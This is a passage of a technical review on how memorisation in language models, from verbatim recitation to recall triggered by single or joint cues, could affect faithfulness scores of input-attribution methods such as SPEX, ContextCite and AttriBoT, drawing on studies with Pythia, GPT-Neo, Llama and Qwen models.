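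The token that decides whether recitation starts can be a common one. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, searched about 16 million Wikipedia passages in the Pile and kept the 4,047 that GPT-Neo 125M continued perfectly for 50 tokens. They shortened each prompt until the continuation stopped resembling the original, to find where the model leaves the memorised text. One shortened prompt describes a man named Marek as a Polish weightlifter. If a full stop comes next, the model continues with the memorised "He", but if "who" comes next, it writes "competed" and departs from the training text. The full stop has this effect only because of the rest of the sentence before it, so this is joint recall. An experiment that altered only the last token would make it look like a single cue.

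### A trigger spread over several tokens

When a memorised passage comes from a model's ordinary training data, it is hard to tell which tokens the model recalls and which any competent model would have predicted. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) avoided this problem in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* by inserting the text themselves. They took partly trained models from Pythia, another open family trained on the Pile, and continued training two copies of each. One copy was trained on the ordinary data, and the other on the same data with a few new web texts inserted at regular intervals. The first copy shows what the model would have written without memorising the inserted texts.

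To find out which prompt tokens a recited token depended on, they used interchange interventions. While the model was reciting, they replaced its internal representation of one prompt token at one layer with a representation from an unrelated text. If the next token changed, it depended on the replaced representation. They did this for 50 planted sequences in a model with 160 million parameters and saw similar patterns in one with 6.9 billion.

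Only some of the recited tokens depended on the prompt that triggered the recitation, and their share fell as the recitation went on. Others depended on nearby grammar. For example, a closing bracket depended on the opening one. Where the text had no clear structure, the recited tokens depended on more of the prompt's tokens, particularly rare ones. No single representation in the prompt determined the whole sequence.

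A faithfulness score for a long answer could therefore mix dependence on the passage with dependence on earlier parts of the answer. Each token's probability is computed given the answer tokens before it, which masking leaves in place. If the opening words of a memorised answer are enough to bring back the rest, masking the passage will lower the probability of the first few tokens and hardly affect the others. Lasy and colleagues found evidence compatible with this in GPT-Neo. They identified 141 internal connections, 0.43% of the total, that controlled whether recitation began. Disrupting these connections also stopped recitation already under way, cutting the share of cases in which the memorised token was the model's first choice from 97% to 12%. The 14 connections that controlled continuation had much less effect on whether recitation began.

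Different answer tokens may also depend on different cues. Suppose an answer has two tokens, each cued by a different name in the passage, and each token has a probability of 0.95 when its name is present and 0.10 when it is absent. An additive surrogate then fits the answer's log-probability perfectly, but its R² on the probability scale is only 0.75. The researcher's choice of scale therefore partly determines whether cues appear to trigger recall separately or jointly.

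### Recited or guessed

Huang and colleagues examined 2,000 tokens that a model recited from planted texts. A second model, which had not seen those texts, correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens, and the researchers concluded that ordinary language modelling accounts for that quarter. The two models shared much of the computation even for the remaining tokens. When the researchers gave a layer of the second model inputs from the memorising one, the second model could often produce the next memorised token with its own weights.

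*Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, AAAI 2026) applied this distinction to larger models and a much larger set of passages. The study started with Pile sequences that Pythia models of 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters continue exactly for 32 tokens after a 32-token prompt. It labelled a sequence as guessed if its text followed a repeating or counting template, or if the prompt and continuation shared enough word sequences, and as recalled otherwise. One guessed example is drawing code in which each line repeats the previous one with the numbers raised by one. A recalled example is a news report on the Germanwings air crash that occurs 783 times in the Pile.

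They then trained image-recognition networks to tell the classes apart from the models' attention weights alone. The score on the worst class was 89.0% with three classes (guessed, recalled and not memorised), compared with 64.7% for an earlier four-class scheme that separated sequences by how often they occurred in the training data. Guessing and recall therefore seem to involve different processing. For guessed text, the informative attention was in the lower layers and linked the continuation to matching parts of the prompt. For recalled text, it was in the final layers and linked each token to the few just before it.

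The distinction weakens the older evidence. Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of Stoehr and colleagues' samples were code, which is easy to continue because its syntax is strict, and they doubt that the low-layer attention head matters for every kind of memorisation. The same doubt applies to the replacement experiment. If the model continues a list by copying its pattern, replacing a token in that pattern can disrupt the continuation without affecting any memory. Some of the apparent recall cues may therefore be ordinary reading cues, and confusing the two is the concern about faithfulness scores. However, Dentan and colleagues altered no tokens, so they cannot say how many cues the recalled group needs.

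### Keeping only a short stretch

The closest approach to a sufficiency test uses random text, which nobody could guess. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (Speicher, Khan and colleagues, 2024) trained models repeatedly on random strings of 1,024 letters until they could reproduce them. For each position in a string, the test kept a short stretch of letters just before it, replaced everything earlier, and checked whether the model still predicted the right letter.

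After 30 training passes over a string drawn from 26 letters, Pythia-1B predicted the next letter correctly almost every time from a preceding stretch shorter than 5% to 10% of the string, provided that random letters from the same alphabet replaced everything before that stretch. Replacing the earlier part with one repeated letter lowered accuracy, and deleting it made accuracy collapse. Halving or doubling the amount of random filler made no difference.

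An explanation that selects the last few dozen letters would thus score very well on sufficiency if the other letters are randomly replaced and badly if they are deleted, even though the model and the memorised string are the same. The random filler contains no information about the next letter, but it helps the model identify the type of string. Recall of natural passages may depend on similar background. If it does, a mask that removes this background will make recall seem to need many cues, when a mask that keeps it would show that a few are enough.

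Even in the short stretch, the letters have to act together as a cue. A string of 1,024 letters contains 1,023 neighbouring pairs, but a 26-letter alphabet allows only 676 different pairs, so most pairs occur in several places with different letters after them. There are 17,576 possible triples, so a triple that appears in the string usually appears only once. A model that uses only the letters therefore needs about three in a row to identify its position in the string. With a seven-letter alphabet it needs about five, which fits the finding that strings from smaller alphabets required longer stretches.

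Words can be far more distinctive than letters, and a single word may sometimes be enough to trigger recall. *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models* (Álvarez Lucendo, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft, describes a case from Morris and colleagues in which a model reproduced an entire sequence of Japanese words from one token. Among 260,000 training samples, this one had the most unusual words for the corpus. It is the clearest example of recall from a single cue in this literature, but it is an extreme case.

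### How many tokens the model needs together

Álvarez Lucendo's thesis studies the number of joint cues experimentally. Each artificial sequence has 50 random tokens followed by 50 tokens from a lookup table. To look up one of the later tokens, the model needs its position and exactly K of the first 50 tokens, and fewer than K are not enough. The thesis calls K the "K-arity" of the data. Recall of the correct continuation depends on a single cue when K = 1 and is an AND function of several cues when K is higher, which additive surrogates fit poorly.

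Small GPT-2-style models trained from scratch memorised the K = 1 sequences fastest, then K = 2, then K = 3. In one-layer models with fixed cue positions, attention to the cue peaked at about 0.60 for K = 1 and about 0.16 for K = 2. For K = 3, the attention pattern was too noisy to show three clean lookups.

A second experiment suggests why models might come to rely on distinctive tokens. All the prefixes carried 240 bits of information, but some were 120 tokens long and drawn from a vocabulary of four, while others were 24 tokens long and drawn from a vocabulary of 1,024. The models memorised the 24-token prefixes fastest. With a large vocabulary, two sequences rarely share a token at the same position, so one or two tokens are usually enough to identify the right sequence.

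In the thesis, Álvarez Lucendo found no sign that this principle carries over to ordinary text. If it did, models would tend to learn recall from a few rare cues first, as the worry about faithfulness scores assumes. Models memorised Wikipedia passages at nearly the same rate with or without a unique token at a fixed place. Translating the prefixes, and adding an identifier to the translations, also made little difference. The thesis leaves open whether the principle fails for natural language or whether other cues hide its effect.

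The thesis attributes the null results to the many redundant signals in natural text, which it describes as a higher effective arity. But it defines arity as the number of tokens that are all required, and a model can lose any one redundant signal and still identify the passage. Attention spreads out whether the tokens are all required or redundant, so attention maps cannot show which is the case. Masking tokens after training could show this, but the thesis measures how quickly models memorise and does not include such a test.

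### Recall that survives a change of context

People usually give today's models a document and a question, not just the start of a web page. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, tested whether placing a document before the prompt disturbs recitation. They drew 50,000 web passages from the Pile and used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Falcon and OLMo 2 with seven or eight billion parameters. For each passage, they measured the probability of the next 32 tokens given the prefix alone, the prefix preceded by a related document, and the prefix preceded by an unrelated one. They counted a passage as extractable if the average probability per token exceeded roughly 0.61.

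Depending on the model and prefix length, between 69 and 858 passages met this threshold in at least one condition. Most met it in all three, and those that didn't were mainly close to the threshold. Longer prefixes made recall steadier. For Llama 3 with a 32-token prefix, replacing the unrelated document with a related one typically cut the continuation's probability by about 70%, compared with about 4% for a 128-token prefix.

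The prefix in these prompts acts like a question that stays fixed while the document changes. The passages that remained extractable throughout are therefore the closest this work comes to showing context-independent recall. Here "context-independent" means only that recall does not depend on the added document, since it may still depend heavily on tokens in the prefix. Satvaty and colleagues had no matching models that had never seen the passages, so some of the passages that remained extractable may be easy to guess without memorisation.

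A prefix's position can matter as well as its content. In experiments with models of one and eight billion parameters, *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) found that short prefixes triggered recitation best when they came from the very beginning of the model's input window during training, and lost their effect when they came from further in. A benchmark passage usually follows instructions and may start anywhere in an article, so its cues could be weaker than those in the usual recitation test. However, *Apertus* (2025) trained an open model with Goldfish Loss, which leaves selected tokens out of the training objective, and found no such sharp decline among the model's most-memorised sequences.

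A model can also recall a passage when the prompt differs from the original wording. Huang and colleagues took versions of GPT-Neo 125M that had been trained to forget certain passages, using three existing methods, and tried about 1,000 variants of each prompt, shifting its boundaries or replacing words with similar ones. For two of the three methods, the share of passages they could extract in full rose from 22% with the original prompts to 56% with the best variant. Only one of the thousand or so variants had to succeed, so this does not mean that recall usually survives a changed word. But several prompts can trigger recall of the same passage, and a model that no longer recalls it from the prompt a researcher tested may still recall it from others.

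### From recitation to answering questions

A single cue can be enough to trigger recall, but nobody has shown that this is typical, so the perturbation studies support a weaker claim than the argument about inflated scores needs. In some passages, the model stops reciting when one token is lost, but in the best-documented cases recall depends on that token together with its surroundings. The model still recites other passages after most single-token replacements, or when a completely different document precedes them.

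None of these researchers evaluated an attribution method. Lasy and colleagues do report "faithfulness" scores, using a formula that resembles rescaled sufficiency, but their scores are for circuits, which are sets of connections inside the network. These scores do not measure whether a list of input tokens explains the output.

Reciting a passage is also a different task from answering a question about it. A recitation has to reproduce dozens of tokens exactly, while "Newport" is a single word that may have appeared in thousands of differently worded training pages. Such a fact could well have more cues than a newsletter notice does, and the question may contain one that is never masked. The comparison groups differ too. A non-memorised web page can continue in many reasonable ways, so perturbing it easily changes the continuation. An unseen question about a passage normally has one answer,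 which the passage states, and a model with good reading comprehension may keep giving that answer when the passage is perturbed.

Light masking is another obstacle. Replacing one token in a 50-token prefix leaves 98% of it intact. With random masks that light, an additive surrogate would reach an R² of 0.97 even if recall required four cues together. None of these studies applied the much heavier uniform random masks to natural passages that a model had memorised.

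## Masking benchmark inputs: how much outputs change

People who develop attribution methods apply heavy random masks to natural text, often thousands of times per input. They use standard benchmarks but do not check which items the model has memorised. Their results show how much outputs change when text is missing and how many parts of the input matter, which is enough to test some of the predictions about memorised items even without a comparison group of unseen ones.

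### Thousands of masks per input

Fitting a surrogate with interactions requires finding the few combinations of words or sentences that matter, and a context of 100 sentences has 2^100 possible combinations. In SPEX, Kang and colleagues solve this with error-correcting codes, which let a receiver reconstruct a message sent over a noisy line. They choose the masks so that each small combination would produce its own pattern of rises and falls in the model's output. A decoder then identifies the combinations from the observed outputs, and the surrogate is the sum of their effects.

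They tested SPEX on 160 film reviews, 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting facts in a paragraph. A small classifier, DistilBERT, classified the reviews as positive or negative, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the questions. To hide parts of an input, they replaced them with a placeholder for an unknown word, but they always left the question visible. They fitted each surrogate on about 16,000 to 43,000 masks, depending on the length of the input, then tested it on new random masks.

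The table gives the average R² for the shortest and longest inputs in each dataset. The additive column shows the better of two methods that score each part separately.

| Dataset | Parts masked | Parts per input | Additive R² | SPEX R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Words | 8–15 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | Words | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA | Sentences | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
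| HotpotQA | Sentences | 64–127 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| DROP | Words | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| DROP | Words | 512–1,023 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, needs about a tenth as many model runs. It fits a series of small decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs, with each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and then converts the trees into a Fourier expansion. It uses at most about 5,300 masks for a context of 100 sentences. On average, its surrogates were about 15% to 25% more faithful than additive ones. Roughly 200 terms were enough for film reviews and captioned images, but the paper gives no such figure for HotpotQA or DROP.

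All three text datasets are public and predate Llama 3.2, which came out in 2024. The film reviews date from 2011 and 2013, HotpotQA from 2018 and DROP from 2019. The model could therefore have trained on the passages, questions and answers. Yet neither paper reports a no-context baseline or the output variance under masking, or discusses whether the model had memorised the test items.

The variance and the no-context output would both have been easy to report. The variance is the denominator of R², so it has to be calculated anyway. The formula that generates SPEX's masks produces one that hides the entire context, so the no-context output should exist for every question. Publishing these outputs would show how many questions Llama could answer without the articles.

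The ProxySPEX paper is unclear about which model it used. The main text names Llama models with eight billion parameters for the two question-answering datasets, while the appendix names the three-billion-parameter model from the earlier study. This matters for memorisation because larger models generally recall more facts.

### Does one sentence decide the answer?

The model may well have seen HotpotQA, but the R² values do not look like recall from a single cue. If one sentence triggered each answer, an additive surrogate would reach an R² close to 1. On the shortest HotpotQA contexts, it reached 0.38. R² rose to 0.63 when the surrogate included pairs of sentences, 0.77 with triples and 0.84 with groups of four. SPEX predicted 87% of the variance in the same outputs, so noise cannot explain the low additive score. The gap between 38% and 87% means that about half of the variance came from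 combinations of sentences.

This average could hide a minority of items with one-cue recall. For example, a fifth of the questions could have an additive R² of 1 if the rest averaged about 0.23. Results for the longer contexts are also harder to interpret, because SPEX's own R² falls to between 0.57 and 0.67. Without the variance of the outputs, it's impossible to tell whether the surrogate missed real structure or the outputs varied so little that much of the variation was noise.

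The interactions could come from the model needing two sentences together (AND), as HotpotQA's designers intended, or from either sentence being enough (OR). In the Fourier expansion, the pair's term is +¼z₁z₂ for AND and −¼z₁z₂ for OR, so its sign distinguishes the two cases. The terms for the single sentences are the same in both.

The surrogates contain these signs, but neither paper reports how often each sign occurs across a dataset. Butler and colleagues report that interactions are usually hierarchical. In more than 80% of cases where a combination was among the strongest, the smaller combination left after dropping one of its parts was too. Both AND and OR have this property, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

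HotpotQA also comes with human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues found that SPEX's strongest interactions matched these labels better than the interactions found by two other methods. In one context of 128 sentences, the most important three-sentence interaction was exactly the three labelled sentences. This match would be expected from a model that answers from the articles, but it could also come from recall, because the labelled sentences name the people and places that the question is about and so are the most likely cues for it.

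R² can depend heavily on the task. With 8 to 15 parts per input, the additive R² is 0.84 for film reviews and 0.38 for HotpotQA. A classifier that mostly adds up praise and criticism would produce this difference without having memorised anything. The models and the size of the masked parts also differ, so comparing seen reviews with unseen questions would provide very little evidence about memorisation.

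The SPEX experiments include one case in which memory probably did influence the answer. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a changed version of the trolley problem, a famous moral puzzle, in which the runaway trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. Pulling the lever is now pointless, but 92.1% of the time the model chose the answer that fits the original puzzle. SPEX identified four words that jointly pushed the model towards this mistake: both occurrences of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever". The researchers suggest that the model "may be over-fit" to the original.

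If the team is right, several cues acted together to trigger the memory, and additive surrogates fit such joint effects poorly. A smaller Llama model made the same mistake, but different words contributed most to it. These are single examples, and the team did not test whether the models would also misread an unfamiliar puzzle of the same form.

### A removal score that rewards confidence

SPEX's second test comes closer to measuring how much the output changes. It removes the r parts that the surrogate considers most influential and reports

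removal score = |f(all) − f(after removal)| / |f(all)|

For the question-answering datasets, f is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. When the model is confident, f is close to zero, so the denominator of the removal score is small. Suppose removing three sentences lowers f from −1 to −2 on one question and from −0.1 to −1.1 on another. In both cases, the answer's tokens become about 2.7 times less likely on average, but the removal score is 1 for the first question and 10 for the second.

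The score could therefore be inflated for memorised items. If memorisation makes a model more certain of its original answer, the same fall in log-probability gives a higher score. This applies to cue-triggered recall, where the answer depends on the removed text. With context-independent recall, the numerator would be close to zero as well as the denominator. The ordinary top-k drop has no such denominator and would be 1 per token for both questions.

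### Removing the whole source text

Researchers were comparing outputs with and without the source text well before SPEX. Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, studied BART, a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to summarise news. For every token in a summary, they compared the full model's prediction with three others:

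- the general language model, given only the summary so far
- the summarisation model, given the summary so far but no article
- the summarisation model, given the summary so far and part of the article

The distance between two predictions is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over the whole vocabulary, and ranges from 0 to 2. On XSum, a dataset of one-sentence news summaries, both models without the article came within 0.5 of the full model for 17.6% of tokens, and only the summarisation model did for another 2.1%. The summarisation model could therefore predict at least 19.7% of its tokens about as well without the article. Neither model came within 0.5 for 69.6% of tokens.

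Most of the 17.6% does not reflect memory of particular articles. About half were prepositions and determiners such as "the", which grammar largely dictates. Others were well-known names. After "Sadiq", for example, BART gave "Khan" a probability of 0.99 whether or not its input included the article.

Xu and Durrett compared attribution methods only on tokens that depended on the article. This sensibly keeps context-independent recall out of the scores, but not cue-triggered recall. They give five examples from a story about the London mayoral election, two of which show opposite kinds of dependence. In each example, they tested the article token that mattered most when they masked tokens one at a time.

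| Token in the summary | Article token tested | Probability when only that token is added to an empty input | Probability when only that token is masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cameron" (after "David") | "minister" | 0.01 → 0.90 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| Start of "Sadiq" | "Khan" | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.97 → 0.38 |

In the first row, one cue was enough to trigger recall. With only "minister" visible, the model could not have copied "Cameron" from the article, so it must have known who the prime minister was. An explanation that names only "minister" has a sufficiency loss of 0.09, which is good, but a comprehensiveness of zero, the same score an irrelevant word would get. This is because other parts of the full article were enough to produce the name, as in the OR case. In the second row, the model relied on a token that was not enough by itself, as in the AND case. Both patterns occurred in the same one-sentence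 summary.

They also looked for the benchmark's articles in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages similar to the data used to train many language models. They searched for long word sequences from the reference summaries of a second news dataset, CNN/DM, and found matches for 512 of 11,490 test items (4.5%). The true share is probably higher, because they searched only two news sites over three months. They conclude that the general language model had probably memorised some articles and their summaries.

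Xu and Durrett did not compare attribution scores for those 512 items with scores for the rest, though the comparison would have been a first test of whether contamination inflates faithfulness. They ran their main evaluation of attribution methods on XSum instead.

### Splitting an answer into memory and context

Lou and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to interactions. Their prompts consist of a premise and a question, such as "Caren works as a teacher" followed by "Emily is the colleague of Caren, Emily works as a". They measure the interactions among words in the question and split each one as they split the model's overall confidence. An interaction's strength without the premise counts as memorisation, and the change when the premise is added counts as an in-context effect. They average that change over ten wordings of the prompt with the same meaning, and put whatever is particular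 to one wording into a third, "chaotic" category.

In one of their examples, a model predicts "piano" partly because of an interaction between the words "Emily" and "plays". They attribute 76% of this interaction to memorisation because that share was present without the premise. When they replaced "Emily" with "Joshua Bell", a famous violinist, the model answered "violin".

Across three models, memorisation made up between 47% and 54% of the total strength of all effects, and in-context effects made up between 39% and 45%. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the highest in-context share and OPT-1.3B, the smallest model, had the lowest. The memorisation share includes effects that the premise cancels, so it does not measure how much of an answer comes from memory. For example, if an interaction has a strength of 1 without the premise and the premise cancels it, the method counts one unit of memorisation and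 one unit of in-context effect. Memorisation then makes up 50% of the total even though it no longer affects the output.

The study's main finding is that such cancellation was common. Without the premise, the models used interactions of every size. Adding the premise removed mostly those involving many words, and strengthened or reversed a few involving fewer words. The premise made the models' behaviour simpler, contrary to the assumption behind the worry about inflated scores.

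This evidence is limited in two ways. First, Emily and Caren are invented, so the model can't have memorised facts about them. Lou and colleagues count as memorisation anything the model would output without the premise, including a guess that a woman named Emily is a teacher. Second, they masked only words in the question, so their results don't show whether a word in a passage can trigger recall, which is the case that would raise scores most.

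### How few interactions reproduce an output

Two studies from 2026 confirm that a small share of all possible interactions can reproduce a model's outputs, as expected from the sparsity theorem. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) masked words in multiple-choice questions and their answer options. One question was which of chickens, dogs, frogs and turtles does not lay eggs. They found that the strongest 3% or 5% of interactions matched the model's output under every possible mask with very little error.

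The explanation is less sparse than the percentage suggests. The egg question has 13 maskable words, which give 8,192 masks and, counting AND and OR interactions separately, 16,384 possible interactions. Three per cent of those is about 490. Representing 8,192 outputs with 490 numbers is a large saving, but a person could not read through such an explanation.

In the later of their two studies, Lou and colleagues found 50 to 150 interactions per prompt when models predicted the next word of financial and Wikipedia text. A surrogate built from these interactions closely matched the models' outputs under all masks. Some of the interactions were OR interactions, in which either of two words has the same effect as both together. For example, "fly" and "airspace" each lowered the probability of "rules" as the next word, and both together lowered it no further.

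Neither result indicates memorisation. The egg question comes with no passage, so a model can answer it only from knowledge stored in its weights, whereas the film-review classifier can find everything it needs in the review. A few hundred interaction terms were enough in both cases, so the number of interactions does not show whether a model is using stored knowledge or reading its input.

Qin and colleagues also tested trivial edits to the prompt, such as changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS". In their case studies, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions changed sign or size substantially even when the model gave the same answer. A comparison of seen and unseen items would therefore need the same prompt format for both, since a difference in formatting could otherwise look like an effect of memorisation.

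### Biographies that survive masking

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in linking a faithfulness score to stored knowledge. The researchers used WikiBio, which pairs fact boxes from Wikipedia biographies with text. They turned each box into a list of short sentences and told Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to write a biography using only those facts. They then removed the sentences that an explanation had picked out for one statement in the biography, had the model write a new biography, and used a second model to judge whether it still supported the original statement.

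Rezaee and colleagues call this score comprehensiveness, but it measures how much of the output survives when sentences are removed from the input, so a lower score is better. Removing random sentences left a score of 0.65 for Llama and 0.81 for Gemma. Removing the sentences chosen by the best method for each model still left about 0.42. Rezaee and colleagues explain the remaining score by saying that models "can generate plausible text from parametric memory", meaning knowledge stored in their weights.

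This is plausible for famous people, but Rezaee and colleagues' scoring method could produce a floor without any memory. The judging model normally classifies a text as supporting a statement, contradicting it or doing neither. They discard the third option and divide all the probability between the first two. If a new biography leaves out the person's birthplace, "neither" would be the right verdict on a statement about it. The score then depends on how much probability the judging model assigns to each of the two wrong verdicts, and it could easily land near 0.5.

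Two other versions of the score don't use the judging model. One measures how similar the new text is in meaning to the original statement. The other uses the probability of the original statement, rescaled so that 0 corresponds to an empty context and 1 to the full one. On the rescaled version, removing the sentences whose wording matched the statement left a score of 0.20 for Llama and 0.25 for Gemma. Subtracting the no-context baseline therefore makes the floor much lower, which fits the memory explanation. But it also removes anything a model could guess, such as that a biography will mention when its subject was born. Repeating the experiment with invented people would show how much of the floor remains without memorisation.

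### Other causes of the same patterns

Four other things can make an output depend on few or no parts of the input, and each can be mistaken for one or more kinds of recall.

Label bias, a preference for one answer regardless of the input, makes outputs change little when inputs are masked. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, tested Llama and Mistral models on e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and on the fact-checking dataset FEVER. Before fine-tuning, accuracy was close to chance. Their faithfulness test masks the words that an explanation names and checks whether the predicted label changes. If a model answers "entailment" to everything, masking never changes its answer, so every explanation fails this test but would pass a sufficiency test. Context-independent recall has the same effect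 on both tests.

A no-context baseline cannot separate these two causes either, since the answer stays the same either way. Accuracy can help, because a model that remembers the answers should be right more often than one that always gives the same label. Excluding wrong answers, as some earlier studies did, does not remove the bias, because a model that always answers "supports" is right about every supported claim. Fayyaz and colleagues kept all the items and fine-tuned the models on 5,000 training examples from each of the two datasets, which raised accuracy considerably. They suggest that low accuracy may explain why earlier faithfulness results were inconclusive.

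A dataset shortcut is a regularity that lets a model predict the answer without doing the task. Xu and Durrett found clear examples in XSum, including a recurring phrase that introduces a "series of letters from African journalists" and starts about 0.5% of the training summaries. In XSum's training summaries, "from" followed "letters" 49% of the time, compared with 3% in CNN/DM. A summarisation model that has learned this pattern can continue the phrase without the article. It need not remember any particular summary to do so, and it would apply the pattern equally well to a new article in the series.

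Questions can also contain shortcuts. If a question asks which of two people was born first, a model with no passage and no knowledge of either person will be right half the time by guessing. It can do better if the answer to most such questions in the dataset is the person mentioned first. Its output will then change little when a researcher masks the passage, which again looks like context-independent recall.

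Repeated information in the passage has a different effect. If an article gives a club's location in three places, masking one of them leaves the answer intact, even though the model reads the article every time. The WikiBio results allow a rough check for this. On the rescaled version of the score, keeping only the sentences that matched a statement restored 0.92 of the context's effect for Llama, and keeping only the other sentences restored 0.20. If each sentence contributed separately, the two shares would add up to 1. They add up to 1.12 for Llama and 1.22 for Gemma, so the information provided by the two groups of sentences overlapped somewhat. The facts could partly imply one another, as a birthplace suggests a nationality, or several different facts could each cue the model's memory of the same person.

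The most ordinary rival explanation is that the passage states the answer in one sentence. Xu and Durrett ran the summarisation model on each sentence of an article separately. For half of the summary tokens in XSum, the model assigned the token a probability of at least 0.96 when given the best single sentence. In CNN/DM, where summaries copy more from the article, the probability was at least 0.95 for three-quarters of the tokens. Reading can also require combining several cues. One e-SNLI item pairs a statement that five children are playing soccer with the claim that there are ten. Annotators marked "Five" and "ten" as the important words, and a reader needs both to see the contradiction.

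Each pattern that masking can reveal therefore has at least two explanations:

| Pattern under masking | Explanation by memory | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The output hardly changes | Context-independent recall | Label bias, or a shortcut in the question |
| One part decides the output | Recall from a single cue | One sentence states the answer, or one word is a shortcut |
| Any one of several parts is enough | Recall from alternative cues | The passage repeats the information |
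| Several parts have to be present together | Recall from joint cues | The model combines several facts |

Neither adding masks nor sorting the existing benchmark items by their no-context baseline would resolve this. The items a model can answer without the passage may be the ones it has memorised, but they are also likely to have common answers, guessable questions or famous subjects. Articles about famous subjects may also repeat the main facts more often. If such items had higher faithfulness scores, any of these differences could be the reason. To rule them out, a researcher would need to test the same questions and passages on a model that has memorised the answers and on one that hasn't.

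## Adding knowledge to a model and measuring its explanations again

Trinh and colleagues have come closest to running this comparison. They taught three language models new material by fine-tuning them, that is, by training the finished models further on a small, chosen dataset. They applied the same attribution methods to the same questions and passages before and after fine-tuning. Any change in the explanations can't be due to the fame of the subject or the difficulty of the question, because both stayed the same.

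### The experiment

The questions come from WMDP-Cyber, a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge with two collections of background documents. Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned the models on only one of the collections. They gave each question a context of six segments, three from each collection. To choose the segments, they cut the documents into 500-token passages, retrieved the ten from each collection that best matched the question and its correct answer, and had GPT-4o rate these for relevance. GPT-4o then rewrote the chosen passages, in shuffled order, as one continuous document, with instructions to keep every fact and add none. The resulting dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 questions and records which collection each segment came from.

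The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B. Fine-tuning added knowledge. Llama's accuracy without any context rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3 8B's rose from 53.8% to 96.8%.

The study compares four attribution methods:

- ContextCite fits a weighted sum to the effects of removing random sets of segments.
- AttriBoT removes one segment at a time and records how far the answer's log-probability falls.
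- TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and keeps the highest-scoring pieces, using both the effect of removing a piece and the effect of showing it alone.
- TokenShapley compares the model's internal vectors for the answer with its vectors for the context, and does not use the answer's probability.

Two of the metrics use the model's accuracy with all six segments, with none, with only the k highest-ranked ones, and with all except those k:

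full-context gain = acc(all) − acc(none)

top-k utility = [acc(top k only) − acc(none)] / full-context gain

removal impact = [acc(all) − acc(all except the top k)] / full-context gain

These metrics are Carton and colleagues' rescaled sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but they use the share of correct answers instead of the model's probability. A segment that only makes the model more confident in a wrong answer therefore gets no credit. Trinh and colleagues calculate both metrics on the base model, before fine-tuning, and take their geometric mean.

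Ranking consistency compares a method's ranking of the six segments on the base model with its ranking on the fine-tuned model. If A_d is the share of segments that the two rankings have in common among their top d, then

ranking consistency = (1 − ρ) × (A₁ + ρA₂ + ρ²A₃ + …)

The main results use ρ = 0.5, so agreement on the top segment makes up half of the score, agreement on the top two makes up a quarter, and so on.

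The last metric tests whether attribution scores reveal where a segment came from:

source separation = segments with the correct source label / all segments

Trinh and colleagues derive source labels from the attribution scores, because attribution methods do not produce labels themselves. With AttriBoT, for example, they label a segment as evidence from the context if it has at least a sixth of the total positive score, and as in-weights knowledge otherwise. Guessing the labels would give 0.5.

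### How the rankings changed

Every method ranked the segments quite differently after fine-tuning:

| Ranking consistency | ContextCite | TokenShapley | AttriBoT | TracLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

These values indicate even less consistency than they appear to, because random rankings also score above zero. Two random orders of six segments share, on average, d/6 of their top d, which gives a consistency of about 0.31. AttriBoT and TracLLM barely exceed that on the 8B models.

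The rankings changed by more than they would have if fine-tuning had only made segments from the fine-tuning collection less important because the model now knew their content. Suppose that fine-tuning moved all of these segments below the others but otherwise preserved the order. If the original ranking mixed the two kinds at random, the consistency would be about 0.53. All but one of the measured values are lower.

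The changes also don't seem to follow the predicted pattern. The methods did not reliably rank segments the model had trained on below those it hadn't. Source separation stayed close to 0.5 for every method and model, with a best result of 0.52 for TokenShapley on Llama. Trinh and colleagues also tried every possible cut-off on the scores for the two 8B models, and none separated the two kinds of segment.

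A more likely explanation is that fine-tuning made all six segments matter less. If a model can answer from the question alone, removing any one segment has little effect, whichever collection it came from. The six scores are then nearly equal, and small irregularities determine their order. The distribution of the scores supports this. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all use the answer's log-probability, shifted downwards after fine-tuning. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly.

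Two other causes could contribute to the change. If the base and fine-tuned models gave different answers and each answer got its own explanation, the rankings should differ even if both explanations were correct. Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to the facts it learns. Trinh and colleagues did not fine-tune a comparison model on unrelated text, so they cannot say how much of the change came from the new knowledge.

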